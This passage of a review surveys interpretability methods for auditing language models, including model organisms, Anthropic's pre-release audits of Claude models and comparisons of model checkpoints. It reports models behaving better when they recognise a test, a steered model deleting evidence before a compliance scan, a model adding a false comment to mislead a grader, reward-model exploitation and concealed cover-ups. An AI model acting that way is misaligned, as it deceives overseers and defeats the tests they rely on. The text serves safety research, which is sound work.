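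In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (October 2026) proposed that the variation arises partly because planting a behaviour can damage a model's other abilities, which most researchers do not measure. They re-tested 19 of the OLMo models from the *Lottery* experiments and found that the logit lens revealed more about the planted behaviour in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76) and their ability to chat (0.61). Testing a tool on a damaged model could therefore make the tool look worse than it is, whereas the traces left by narrow fine-tuning make it look better.

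The relationship was less consistent in Wang and colleagues' own 163 models, which have biases about patients' sex, age or race in medical questions. The Jacobian lens showed more of the racial bias in models with more medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49), but less of the bias about sex in models that were better at chat (−0.40). Wang and colleagues do not claim that the damage causes these differences.

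They recommend DPO over ordinary fine-tuning, and then moving the weights part of the way back to the original model:

W = (1 − q) · W_original + q · W_trained

In one model with an age bias, setting *q* to 0.8 left the biased behaviour as frequent as before. At 0.6 or below, the bias became too weak for the model to count as a successful organism, although its other abilities and its written reasoning came closer to the original model's. The researchers advise against mixing in chat data unless there is another reason to, because it made the models' written reasoning less natural in every comparison.

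A model organism may also lack the fault its makers describe. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models based on the smaller Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. Only seven passed. The standard was strict, and the result does not apply to the larger Llama models behind AuditBench's main results. Still, an auditor who finds nothing in a model that fails such a check may have had little to find.

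Even better-made model organisms would have faults that somebody chose and planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool that helps find planted behaviours also helps find those that arise naturally. Answering that question requires audits of models in which nobody planted a fault.

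## Audits of Claude models before release

Unlike the models used in auditing games, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, had no planted fault, and nobody knew whether it had a fault at all. Its test results were excellent but hard to trust. For Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the company's account of its tests, researchers gave the model 100 invented scenarios that tempted it to do something wrong. It resisted in all of them, but in more than 80 per cent it also remarked that the scenario looked like a test. If it behaved well because it recognised the tests, it might behave worse in ordinary use.

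### Two checkpoints of Claude Sonnet 4.5

The researchers compared the final model with an early checkpoint from post-training, the stages that follow pretraining, to see what training had changed. They ran both on the same texts and ranked the latents of a sparse autoencoder by how much their average activation had risen. Several sets of texts were honeypots, scenarios that give a model a motive and an apparently safe opportunity to misbehave. In the table, 1 marks the latent that rose most on a set, and a dash means the latent was outside the top ten.

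| Latent | Synthetic honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content and entities | – | 7 | – | – |

The "fake or suspicious content" latent responds to false statements and made-up terms, and makes words such as "fraud" more likely. On the synthetic honeypots, the researchers measured activations only on the prompt, so the model's own remarks about being tested can't have caused the rise there.

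The latents hardly changed on documents like those used in pretraining. On random chat prompts, the latents that changed most concerned conversation format. On questions that invite flattery, latents for factual explanations became more active, which is consistent with the model's lower sycophancy. The honeypot lists also included latents for C# code and for colons in structured data, so someone still had to decide which entries to investigate.

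Some latents had become less active on the honeypots, including one for mystical and often harmful AI characters and one for jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model's alignment had really improved. Sonnet 4.5 may therefore have become both better behaved and better at recognising tests, and these two effects can't be separated using its honeypot scores.

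### Suppressing the signs of a test

The researchers next steered the model away from 14 directions that might represent its recognition of a test. Four were the latents in the table. Six were other latents, for subjects such as fantasy, simulations and tests set by fate or God. The last four came from pairs of short prompts, for example one stating that the assistant is undergoing testing and one stating that it is talking with a user. As a control, the researchers steered away from ten random latents. They ran everything on the 100 synthetic honeypots:

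| Model | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, unaltered | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, one test-related direction suppressed | 0 to 5% for most directions, 8 to 9% at most |
| Sonnet 4.5, one random latent suppressed | 0% |
| Sonnet 4, the previous model | About 11% |

Suppressing any of the 14 directions also made the model mention testing significantly less often, while suppressing the random latents had a smaller effect. In one scenario, the model had been sharing a company's secret techniques with students and could delete the evidence before a compliance scan. The unaltered model refused and did not mention a test. After the researchers suppressed the direction for testing, the model finished its routine work and deleted the files. Recognizing a test may therefore have influenced the original answer, even though the model never mentioned one.

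The model's zero rate of misbehaviour on these honeypots was therefore partly due to its recognising them as tests, though how large a part is hard to judge. Its natural rate could be above 9 per cent, because suppression may have removed only some of that recognition. It could also be lower, because the researchers chose the steering strength to make the effects as visible as possible without making the model incoherent, and because steering against "fake or suspicious content" might also weaken a healthy suspicion of dubious requests. The results with random latents rule out the possibility that any strong disturbance makes the model misbehave. But the researchers matched the random latents in strength only to the other latents, not to the four directions from prompt pairs, and a random latent usually has nothing to do with the scenario. Latents that are equally active on honeypots but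 unrelated to testing would have been a stricter control.

A second experiment used automated audits, in which another model creates a situation and observes what the target does. In one, Sonnet 4.5 ran mining equipment and found that toxic runoff was reaching villages. The unaltered model wrote that the situation was a test and declined to continue. With the "fake or suspicious content" latent suppressed, it put production first despite reports of poisoned villagers. Across the audits, settings with fewer remarks about testing tended to have more bad behaviour, though the trend was noisy. An internal representation of the test may cause both the remarks and the good behaviour, or writing the remark may itself keep the model from misbehaving.

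The researchers also checked whether the four latents explain variation that occurs without steering. They sampled ten answers to each honeypot from the early checkpoint, because the final model produced too few answers without a remark about testing. Among answers without such a remark, the latents were only slightly better than chance at predicting which were misaligned. The latents therefore account for at most a small part of the model's behaviour.

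Anthropic points out that all of this could happen without the model scheming to deceive its examiners. Recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles. In all these experiments, the altered Sonnet 4.5 still did about as well as the earlier Claude models, or better.

### Exaggerating the difference between two models

The same audit included a comparison of outputs. Logit diff amplification, a method from Goodfire, exaggerates whatever distinguishes a new model from an old one:

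amplified score = new score + α · (new score − old score)

Suppose a remark about testing scores 6 points below an ordinary opening in the old model and 3 points below it in the new one. If these are the only two options, the old model makes the remark 0.2 per cent of the time and the new one 5 per cent. With α set to 1, the gap becomes −3 + (−3 + 6) = 0, so the amplified model makes the remark half the time. A few samples are then likely to reveal a tendency they would probably have missed at 5 per cent.

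When the researchers amplified the difference between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, remarks about testing became more frequent and often came earlier. In one scenario, the amplified model mentioned a test when Sonnet 4.5 had not. The amplified model could also be rude to users who got facts wrong, a side effect of reducing sycophancy. The method needs both models' output scores but no dictionary. It can show that a tendency has grown, but not what inside the model produces it.

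### Turning an activation into sentences and back

A latent's label is a short phrase that describes it across many texts. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a way to get a description of a single activation in ordinary sentences. Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so there are no examples from which a model could learn to write one. Their solution is to judge a description by how well a second model can rebuild the activation from it:

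1. The verbaliser, a copy of the model under study, receives an activation *h* in place of a word and writes a description *z*.
2. The reconstructor, a copy of the same model's earlier layers, reads only *z* and produces an estimate ĥ.
3. The error is ‖h − ĥ‖². Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce it, and reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a small error.

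The researchers report the quality of the copy as

variance explained = 1 − (error ÷ error from always guessing the average activation)

A perfect copy scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0. The finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The procedure doesn't require *z* to be readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. In early experiments, some runs degenerated into garbled text while their reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first train both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which alone gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. To check for a code, they also shuffled the descriptions, paraphrased them or translated them into French before passing them on. The scores fell only a little, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

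To test whether the descriptions reflect anything the model uses, the researchers reused the rabbit couplet that had earlier shown planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. On Claude Opus 4.6, the description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse and edited the rhyme words to match, had the reconstructor turn both versions of the description into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. The poem then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

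### What the descriptions explained in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the new autoencoders while auditing Opus 4.6 before its release. Early checkpoints sometimes answered an English prompt in Russian, Arabic or another language. In a prompt that mentioned vodka, the autoencoders' descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka", as if the model took the user for a Russian speaker writing in English. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language long before the model switched to it, and rarely mentioned others.

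Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that the training data contained foreign-language conversations in which somebody had translated the question into English but not the answer, and they later found such data. This is the most convincing of the case studies because the descriptions led to a specific guess about something outside the model, which anyone with the data could check. The partial translation is also the sort of fault that nobody would have thought to plant.

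In another case, the user asked Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a code tool. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. It might have been lying about the tool or relying on its own arithmetic. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and they mentioned deception only at the token where it misreported the result. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. An attribution graph, the kind of diagram used to trace the route from Dallas to Austin, confirmed the first part but did not settle what the model intended. In the graph, latents for numbers ending in 91 were active from the original question onwards and outweighed one for the tool's 92.

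A more worrying example came from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model. Told not to use macros in a task, it used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had used none. Its written reasoning did not explain the line, but the descriptions presented it as a way to mislead a grader.

The researchers studied this kind of concealed reasoning in a simpler setting. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the descriptions mentioned it. When the researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers much more often. However, small changes to the prompt alter the effect, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public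 service.

In each of these cases, the researchers studied one model to explain an odd behaviour that somebody had already noticed. They did not need to compare the model with an earlier checkpoint.

### Measuring a suspicion that the model does not state

Researchers can also use the descriptions to count how often a model recognises a test without saying so. For each transcript, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the activations at 50 random tokens of the model's answer. A grading model then counted the model as aware of the test if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned an evaluation. This rule is sensitive to errors, because even one false mention per thousand descriptions would flag about 5 per cent of transcripts.

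The method flagged two of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude for programming, which gives an idea of the background rate in ordinary use. Both were conversations about designing evaluations. The share flagged exceeded 5 per cent in ten of 16 sets of tests, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its answers.

Nobody can observe how the model represents its situation, so the researchers tried to change that representation. Steering Opus 4.6 towards or away from the idea of being tested moved the measured rate in the expected direction. Rewriting test questions to resemble real requests lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all 11 sets, though some differences were within the noise. These results support using the rate to compare tests, but not treating it as a probability. The rate can also be too low. In a blackmail scenario, the model's answers mentioned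 the test openly more often than the descriptions did, apparently because the 50 tokens seldom came from the part of the answer that mentioned it.

### The auditing game again

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also reused Anthropic's auditing game, with the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that exploits errors in reward models. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the model with various combinations of tools. The agent succeeded if it found that the model had learned about these errors and was exploiting them.

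Some agents succeeded using only conversation and the new autoencoder, without access to the training data. The human team without that access had failed. A successful agent typically got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the autoencoder's descriptions of the answer, and found the behaviour labelled as a known bias of reward models. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text did not reliably help in any combination. It had latents for single habits, such as adding chocolate, but none for the idea that connected them.

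The new autoencoder still raised the agents' success rate when they could search all the training data. But agents given only the pretraining data, which included the invented documents about reward models, did well with a text search alone. They did better than agents with all the data, who wasted effort on the later stages of training because they expected the fault to come from there. The descriptions did not help agents find many more of the model's odd habits, but they did explain what the habits had in common.

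Several choices made success easier than it would be in an unfamiliar model. The verbaliser began as a copy of the faulty model, so its weights already contained what the documents had taught. When its output mentions that material, the information may come from those weights as well as from the activation. Such output still helps an auditor find the fault, but it is weaker evidence of what the activation contained. The researchers also placed the autoencoder at the layer where earlier work had located a latent for reward-model errors. A version placed two thirds of the way through the model, like their other autoencoders, named individual habits but not reward models. Finally, they changed the grading rules from an earlier study to give credit for evidence from the model's internals. Their reason was sensible, but the change favours tools of this kind.

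### Plausible descriptions that are false

The verbaliser often invents details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, it might name a source that the passage never mentions. The researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5 to compare individual statements with the text the model had been reading. Statements about the general theme were true more often than those about names or quotations, and most false statements were at least related to the subject. The share of false statements stayed about the same throughout training, although the reconstructions improved.

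A statement in a description is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. Removing a true statement also tends to damage the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference is too noisy to show whether an individual statement is true.

These checks cover only statements about the text, which anyone can compare with the original. Auditors mostly want to know the model's intentions, which can't be checked this way. A description of a plan to mislead a grader could be an invention that fits the scene, and it would be more persuasive than a list of latents because it reads like an explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend treating the descriptions as hypotheses and testing them with other methods. They also suggest that the verbaliser may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger of a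 backdoor.

The amount of compute required also limits the method. Each activation takes about 500 tokens to describe, so reading a 10,000-token transcript in full would take about 5 million tokens. In practice, an auditor has to choose which parts of a long transcript to read. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

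### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is cheaper because it needs no second language model. Like the logit lens, it translates an activation into a ranked list of single words, but the logit lens fails if the model represents a concept in different directions at different depths. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the J-lens to correct for this. It measures how a small change at a middle layer affects the end of the network:

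J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

scores = W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ, h_final is the residual stream after the last layer, and W_U is the matrix that turns the residual stream into word scores. The average covers 1,000 prompts and includes effects on the current and later positions. It therefore picks out words that an activation generally makes the model more likely to say at some point, and discounts effects that occur in only one context.

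In a model with two dimensions, the output direction for "fake" might be (0, 1), and the later layers might on average swap the two dimensions. If a middle-layer activation is (2, 0), the logit lens gives "fake" a score of 0. The J-lens first applies this swap, which turns the activation into (0, 2), so the score is 2.

The lens produces mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last layers it shows little more than the next word. In between, it can reveal intermediate conclusions. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the words "halfway" and "done" appeared in the middle layers but not in the prompt or the answer. When search results contained a hidden attempt to hijack the model, the lens showed that the model had registered the attack.

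In safety tests, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "panic" that did not appear in the answers. It sometimes also showed "fake" and "fictional", and removing these representations could bring out malicious behaviour. This agrees with the system card's experiment on Sonnet 4.5, which used a different tool. The researchers also applied the lens to two models trained to be faulty. It showed "reward" and "bias" in one that exploited reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one that wrote malicious code.

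The researchers found a more general change when they compared a base model with its post-trained version. In the post-trained model, reactions that suit an assistant, such as sympathy or concern about safety, appeared while the model was still reading the user's message. When the researchers made the model begin an answer that went against its preferences, the lens showed "BUT". Auditors can use these comparisons to see how training changes the use of concepts that have a single-word name, but they could miss concepts without one.

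The same work included a training method that acts on what the lens reads. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in uninterrupted conversations, and words such as "honest" appeared in the middle layers. Removing these representations undid most of the improvement. If developers start to train what a lens displays, they will need to keep checking that the display still matches the model's behaviour.

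Researchers disagree about how widely the lens works. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that it did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Those models are far smaller than Sonnet 4.5, so the result mainly casts doubt on the claim that the correction helps in every transformer. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* notes that the lens can identify which concepts are present but not how the model computed them.

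### Later system cards

Anthropic recommended in 2025 that white-box audits become a standard part of testing before release, and its 2026 system cards move toward that. The April card for Claude Mythos Preview describes how Anthropic monitored activations at scale during reinforcement learning. According to *Section 4b*, a summary by an outside reader, an automated system regularly sampled training transcripts and checked latents for reward hacking, deception, distress and awareness of evaluation. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same set of notes, also lists latents for "avoiding suspicion" and for guilt over wrongdoing. This procedure follows one model through training and looks for alarming latents, so it can miss changes nobody thought to look for.

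The models' recognition of tests continued to complicate the results. In about 29 per cent of the main behavioural tests of Mythos Preview, its activations indicated that it recognised it was being tested. Suppressing this recognition increased deception more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguished evaluations from real use, but that this had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

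Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve what a user wanted. Anthropic concluded from the model's activations that it represents these actions as transgressions while it carries them out. This suggests that the remedy is to change the model's priorities rather than give it better information about which actions are off limits.

Interpretability has had less visible influence on the overall verdicts. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, so the models' behavior outweighed the audits' findings about their internals. Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed its system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and tentatively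 accepted that the risk was still low.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses the results of these alignment assessments as part of its case against unknown, severe misalignment. One limitation it lists is that models may be aware of being evaluated more often than the company believes. The company therefore relies on white-box methods both to check the behavioural tests for this weakness and to estimate how serious it is.

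Nearly all of this evidence comes from a developer examining its own models. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that some headline results depend on internal test systems and configurations unavailable to the public, though it found Anthropic more open than OpenAI and Google about comparisons between models. To repeat the Sonnet 4.5 comparison, an outsider would need the activations of both the final model and a checkpoint that Anthropic has never released.

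## Whether these methods can carry a practical audit

Anthropic could examine Claude Sonnet 4.5's internals because it had the weights, an earlier checkpoint, a trained dictionary and researchers who knew how to use them. Most auditors have less, and even a developer has to decide whether the extra work is worthwhile. In several direct comparisons, simpler methods did as well or better.

### Dictionaries against ordinary probes

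In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders help with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. They compared probes that used the whole activation from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B's chat version with probes that used only one or a few latents. They expected the latent probes to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

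The wording of the prompts was a poor guide to their intent, because the researchers attached jailbreaks to harmful requests and turned other harmful-sounding text into harmless tasks, such as counting its words. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with some of the jailbreaks and harmless tasks held out from training.

| What the probe reads | Familiar kinds of prompt | Unfamiliar kinds of prompt |
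|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| About 20 latents | Good | Distinctly worse |
| One latent | Failed even on the training examples | Much worse |

Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. An ordinary probe also did worse on unfamiliar prompts when given the autoencoder's copy of the activation instead of the original, which suggests the copy had lost relevant information. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the autoencoder had failed to learn a concept of harmful intent or the model has no such single concept and the ordinary probe combines many.

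The latents did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as how often they ended in brackets. The researchers removed these differences before the comparison, which probably helped the ordinary probes too. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that simple methods without an autoencoder found accidental patterns and poor-quality data about as well.

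These results are evidence against dictionaries but not against examining a model's internals, since ordinary probes also use activations. Smith and colleagues recommend such probes as low-compute monitors for unsafe behaviour. An auditor with a specific concern and labelled examples should therefore start with a probe.

### Comparing what two models write

To look for unknown faults, the simplest method is to give two models the same prompts and have a third model describe how their answers differ. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,000 prompts from real conversations. The third model listed the differences between each pair of answers, a program grouped similar differences, and the third model summarised each group as a claim such as "model A uses more tables".

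They compared this with a method that uses a sparse autoencoder. Here a separate "reader" model processes both sets of answers, and the method looks for latents that are active more often on one set. They scored each claim on 500 new prompts:

frequency = prompts where the behaviour appears ÷ all prompts

accuracy = prompts where the claim names the right model ÷ prompts where the behaviour appears

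Earlier work combined how often a behaviour appears and how often the claim about it names the right model into a single score, which can rate an undependable finding as highly as one an auditor can depend on. If a behaviour appears on 5 per cent of prompts and the claim is always right, the score is 0.05. The score is the same if the behaviour appears on every prompt and the claim is right only 52.5 per cent of the time (0.525 − 0.475 = 0.05).

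The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency in three comparisons:

| Models compared | What the methods found |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B before and after training on risky financial advice | Both found the harmful advice. Only the language model noticed that average answers had shrunk from 496 to 68 tokens |
| Gemma 2 9B before and after training to assume that the user is a woman | Neither found the assumption. Both found shorter, poorer answers |
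| Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Both found more tables in the newer version (13.9 per cent of answers, up from 0.7). Only the autoencoder method explicitly reported more mathematical notation |

The claim about harmful advice was always accurate but applied to only 17 of the 500 test prompts (3.4 per cent), so a smaller or less varied set might have missed it. The language model usually described behaviour in general terms, while the autoencoder method often picked out symbols or connecting words. For the Gemini versions, the language model reported tables that organise information, and the autoencoder method reported more pipe characters and hyphens.

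Both methods in this experiment were black-box because the reader model saw only finished text. The experiment therefore did not test the kind of model diffing that compares two models' activations. The Gemma case shows the limit of both methods, since the model never stated its assumption about the user's gender on these prompts and no comparison of the answers could have found it. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's internals might have revealed the assumption, and they do not recommend either method as a complete safety audit.

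Examining a model's internals has an advantage over reading its text when the text leaves out what matters, as when Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests without saying so. Even then, a dictionary was not essential. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the best steering direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Internals can also help explain a fault that is already obvious, such as the Russian answers from early versions of Claude Opus 4.6.

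### What a comparison costs

Storing activations can be expensive on its own. The Delta-Crosscoder trains on about 200 million tokens. For each token, Llama 3.1 8B produces an activation of 4,096 numbers at each layer, or about 8 kilobytes at two bytes per number. The activations from one layer of two such models would take 3.3 terabytes, and those from all 32 layers would take more than 100. Researchers can avoid storing them by recomputing each batch as needed, but both models then have to process the text again whenever training reuses it.

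The dictionary adds to the computation an audit needs. The crosscoder that Jiralerspong and Bricken trained on Llama and Qwen had 131,072 latents, each with separate encoder and decoder weights for each model. That comes to about 2 billion weights to describe one layer, a quarter as many as either model has in total. Lindsey and colleagues (2024) found that a crosscoder needed roughly twice the computation of separate per-layer autoencoders for a comparable result. Their crosscoder covered the layers of one model, so this figure is only a rough guide to the computation needed to compare two models.

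Frontier models have wider activations, and Anthropic's dictionaries for its commercial models already had tens of millions of latents. A developer who wanted to follow 50 checkpoints by training a new crosscoder for each neighbouring pair would need 49 crosscoders, and people or language models would then have to label the results.

Much of this expense is avoidable. Smith and colleagues compared autoencoders trained from scratch on a chat model's conversations with ones adapted from existing autoencoders. They found no systematic difference in how well the latents detected harmful intent, so they recommend adapting. This is encouraging for audits of successive checkpoints, although they tested only the detection of one known concept, not the discovery of new ones. When they reset some latents to make room for new features, the labels became less reliable in some tests.

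An auditor can also work without a dictionary, by comparing neurons as Shone and Dunlap do or by using the activation difference lens. The large costs therefore apply mainly to an auditor who wants a broad list of changes in a model with a varied training history.

### Choosing the other model

Every comparison also depends on the model chosen as the reference. If a developer trains two successive releases with the same flawed reward model, both may flatter users to the same degree, and comparing them will not reveal the flattery.

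| Reference | What the comparison can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Anything that later training changed | Faults from pretraining, and harmful changes among a great many harmless ones |
| Previous release | What the update changed | Faults that the developer has already shipped |
| Another developer's model | Differences between two separate training histories | Faults that both models share |

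A crosscoder that works across architectures makes the last option possible, and this is the best available way to address shared faults. The comparison can reveal a fault only if the other model lacks it. Jiralerspong and Bricken found latents aligned with the Chinese Communist Party in both their Qwen and DeepSeek models. The DeepSeek model was built on a Qwen model, so an auditor who compared the two might have missed the slant. Using several references from different developers would reduce this risk but increase the cost of the audit.

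Long runs of reinforcement learning are another problem for model diffing, which assumes that most of the network stays the same. Most of the successful cases involve short fine-tuning on narrow data. A long run could change so much of the network that the list of differences would be nearly as hard to interpret as the model.

The comparison of Sonnet 4.5's two checkpoints is somewhat reassuring because it found a few large, interpretable changes. However, the autoencoder may have lacked latents for new features, which would have made the difference look smaller than it was.

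An auditor could first measure how far apart two models are. Jiralerspong and Bricken describe existing methods that reduce the distance between differently built models to a single number, which is useful for tasks such as detecting a stolen model. The number might indicate whether a detailed comparison is likely to be readable, though it would not show what had changed. Comparing checkpoints that are closer together would make each difference smaller, but a tendency that grows slowly could then fall below the auditor's threshold in every comparison. The auditor would therefore also have to compare the first checkpoint with the last.

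### Who has access

The choice of method often depends on what the developer is willing to share:

| What the auditor has | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Answers from two models | Have a language model compare the texts |
| Output scores from two models | Exaggerate the difference with logit diff amplification |
| Weights of two models | Compare activations, neurons or weights, or train a crosscoder |
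| Weights, intermediate checkpoints and training data | Use stage-wise diffing and trace a fault to its source |

Outside auditors of commercial models can often see only the models' outputs. Even so, Kempf and colleagues used outputs to find undocumented changes in the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Open-weight models are much easier to study because their developers often release both the base and chat versions, though seldom every checkpoint in between.

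In Anthropic's auditing game, only the teams with access to the training data succeeded. Agents using natural language autoencoders later succeeded without that access, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the autoencoder had not been trained on the data used to plant the fault either. But an auditor needs the target model's weights to build such an autoencoder.

A developer could let outsiders run their own tools on its computers without handing over the weights. This would protect the developer's property and give auditors far more access than the public service does. The auditors would still depend on the developer to provide the right checkpoints and disclose which ones exist. Such an audit can show what happened between two checkpoints, but not whether a fault arose before the first.

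### The turn towards practical uses

These difficulties have changed the goals of some leading teams. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, the Google DeepMind team said it had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering because it was disappointed with the field's progress, including its own, and because existing techniques struggled with large models that act over many steps and reason at length. Backup components obscure the results of interventions, and dictionaries still leave errors that show no sign of disappearing.

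The team regrets how it ran its 2024 research on sparse autoencoders. It had judged them by how accurately they rebuilt activations with a given number of active latents, but nobody knew how much accuracy a useful tool needs. The team learned more from the harmful-intent experiment because it had a clear standard of success.

The DeepMind researchers now choose a practical goal and then a *proxy task*, a measurable problem on today's models that stands in for it. If the goal is to stop models from behaving differently when tested, the task might be to suppress that behaviour in one current model. They try simple methods first, such as prompting, reading the model's reasoning, steering and probing, and develop more complicated methods only if these fail. They allow curiosity-driven exploration but aim to limit it to about two weeks before looking for a task that would validate the findings.

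They want their research to be useful within about ten years, and they give extra weight to the possibility that very capable AI arrives within two to five years. They warn that a proxy can mislead. For example, a lie detector that recognises only explicit thoughts about lying would do well on a test full of them but miss more careful deception. They still consider sparse autoencoders powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but not useful enough to justify the field's investment in them.

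Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later, but gave different reasons. Lindsey wrote on 3 December 2026 that the team had historically focused on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but over the previous year had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason is that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide. Besides the evidence from Claude Mythos 5.2, Lindsey cites OpenAI's finding that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and have tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators of such incidents need to know what led the model to act. Anthropic's team therefore focuses on detecting misalignment that a model does not put into words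 and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research into how models think and how training generalises.

### The case for complete understanding

Many researchers object to judging all interpretability research by its immediate uses. One commenter on the DeepMind post argues that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and gives the example of Newton or Darwin trying to do so before they had a theory. This is a good argument for funding some research without a proxy task, but it doesn't help funders decide which research to choose.

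*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 forum post, makes the more specific complaint that pragmatists judge interpretability research against black-box methods that don't have its overhead. As a result, the work that survives is whatever beats those methods, whether or not it produces understanding. The post's example is natural language autoencoders, where nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may be invented. Both criticisms are fair. But Anthropic used the same tool to find a flaw in its training data that others could check, so a method can be useful even when its workings are unclear.

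Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the ambitious programme on two main grounds in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). First, when two explanations predict the same behaviour, such as that a model is honest or that it is scheming, a mechanistic account can distinguish them where further behavioural tests may not. Gao compares this to using a debugger instead of scattering print statements through a program. Second, future systems will differ from today's, and researchers who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working.

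Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had just offered a way to make the task easier. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained small transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections to trace. For simple tasks such as closing a quotation mark in Python code, the resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

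Models designed to be interpretable take roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability. An auditor also has to examine the model that a company sells, and an explanation of a small, specially built model doesn't automatically apply to it. The DeepMind team acknowledges progress on models designed this way but sees no sign that they will become efficient enough at the frontier.

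If Cammarata is right that ordinary networks are mostly readable, special training may be unnecessary. Cammarata retrained an improved version of the image model InceptionV1 at sizes that varied by a factor of 300 and found it broadly readable at every size. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts, such as all cars instead of particular kinds of car, but did not combine unrelated concepts. Cammarata argues that researchers should study neurons and circuits directly, with AI agents running experiments at scale. These results are the most hopeful recent evidence for the ambitious side, but they concern the parts of a network more than the network as a whole.

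### Showing that a fault is absent

The strongest reason to want complete understanding is that an audit should be able to rule out faults, and a tool that finds only some of them can prove only that a fault exists.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four leading autoencoder designs on artificial data with known features. Three of the four recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, even though they explained about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. A good reconstruction is therefore no evidence that an autoencoder's dictionary contains the feature an auditor needs. Recovering features may be easier or harder in real models, but nobody has a list of their true features to check against.

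The value of a clean result depends on how often the tool finds a fault that exists. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a certain fault, and the tool never raises a false alarm:

| Chance that the tool finds the fault if it exists | Chance that the fault exists after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 8% | 9.3% |
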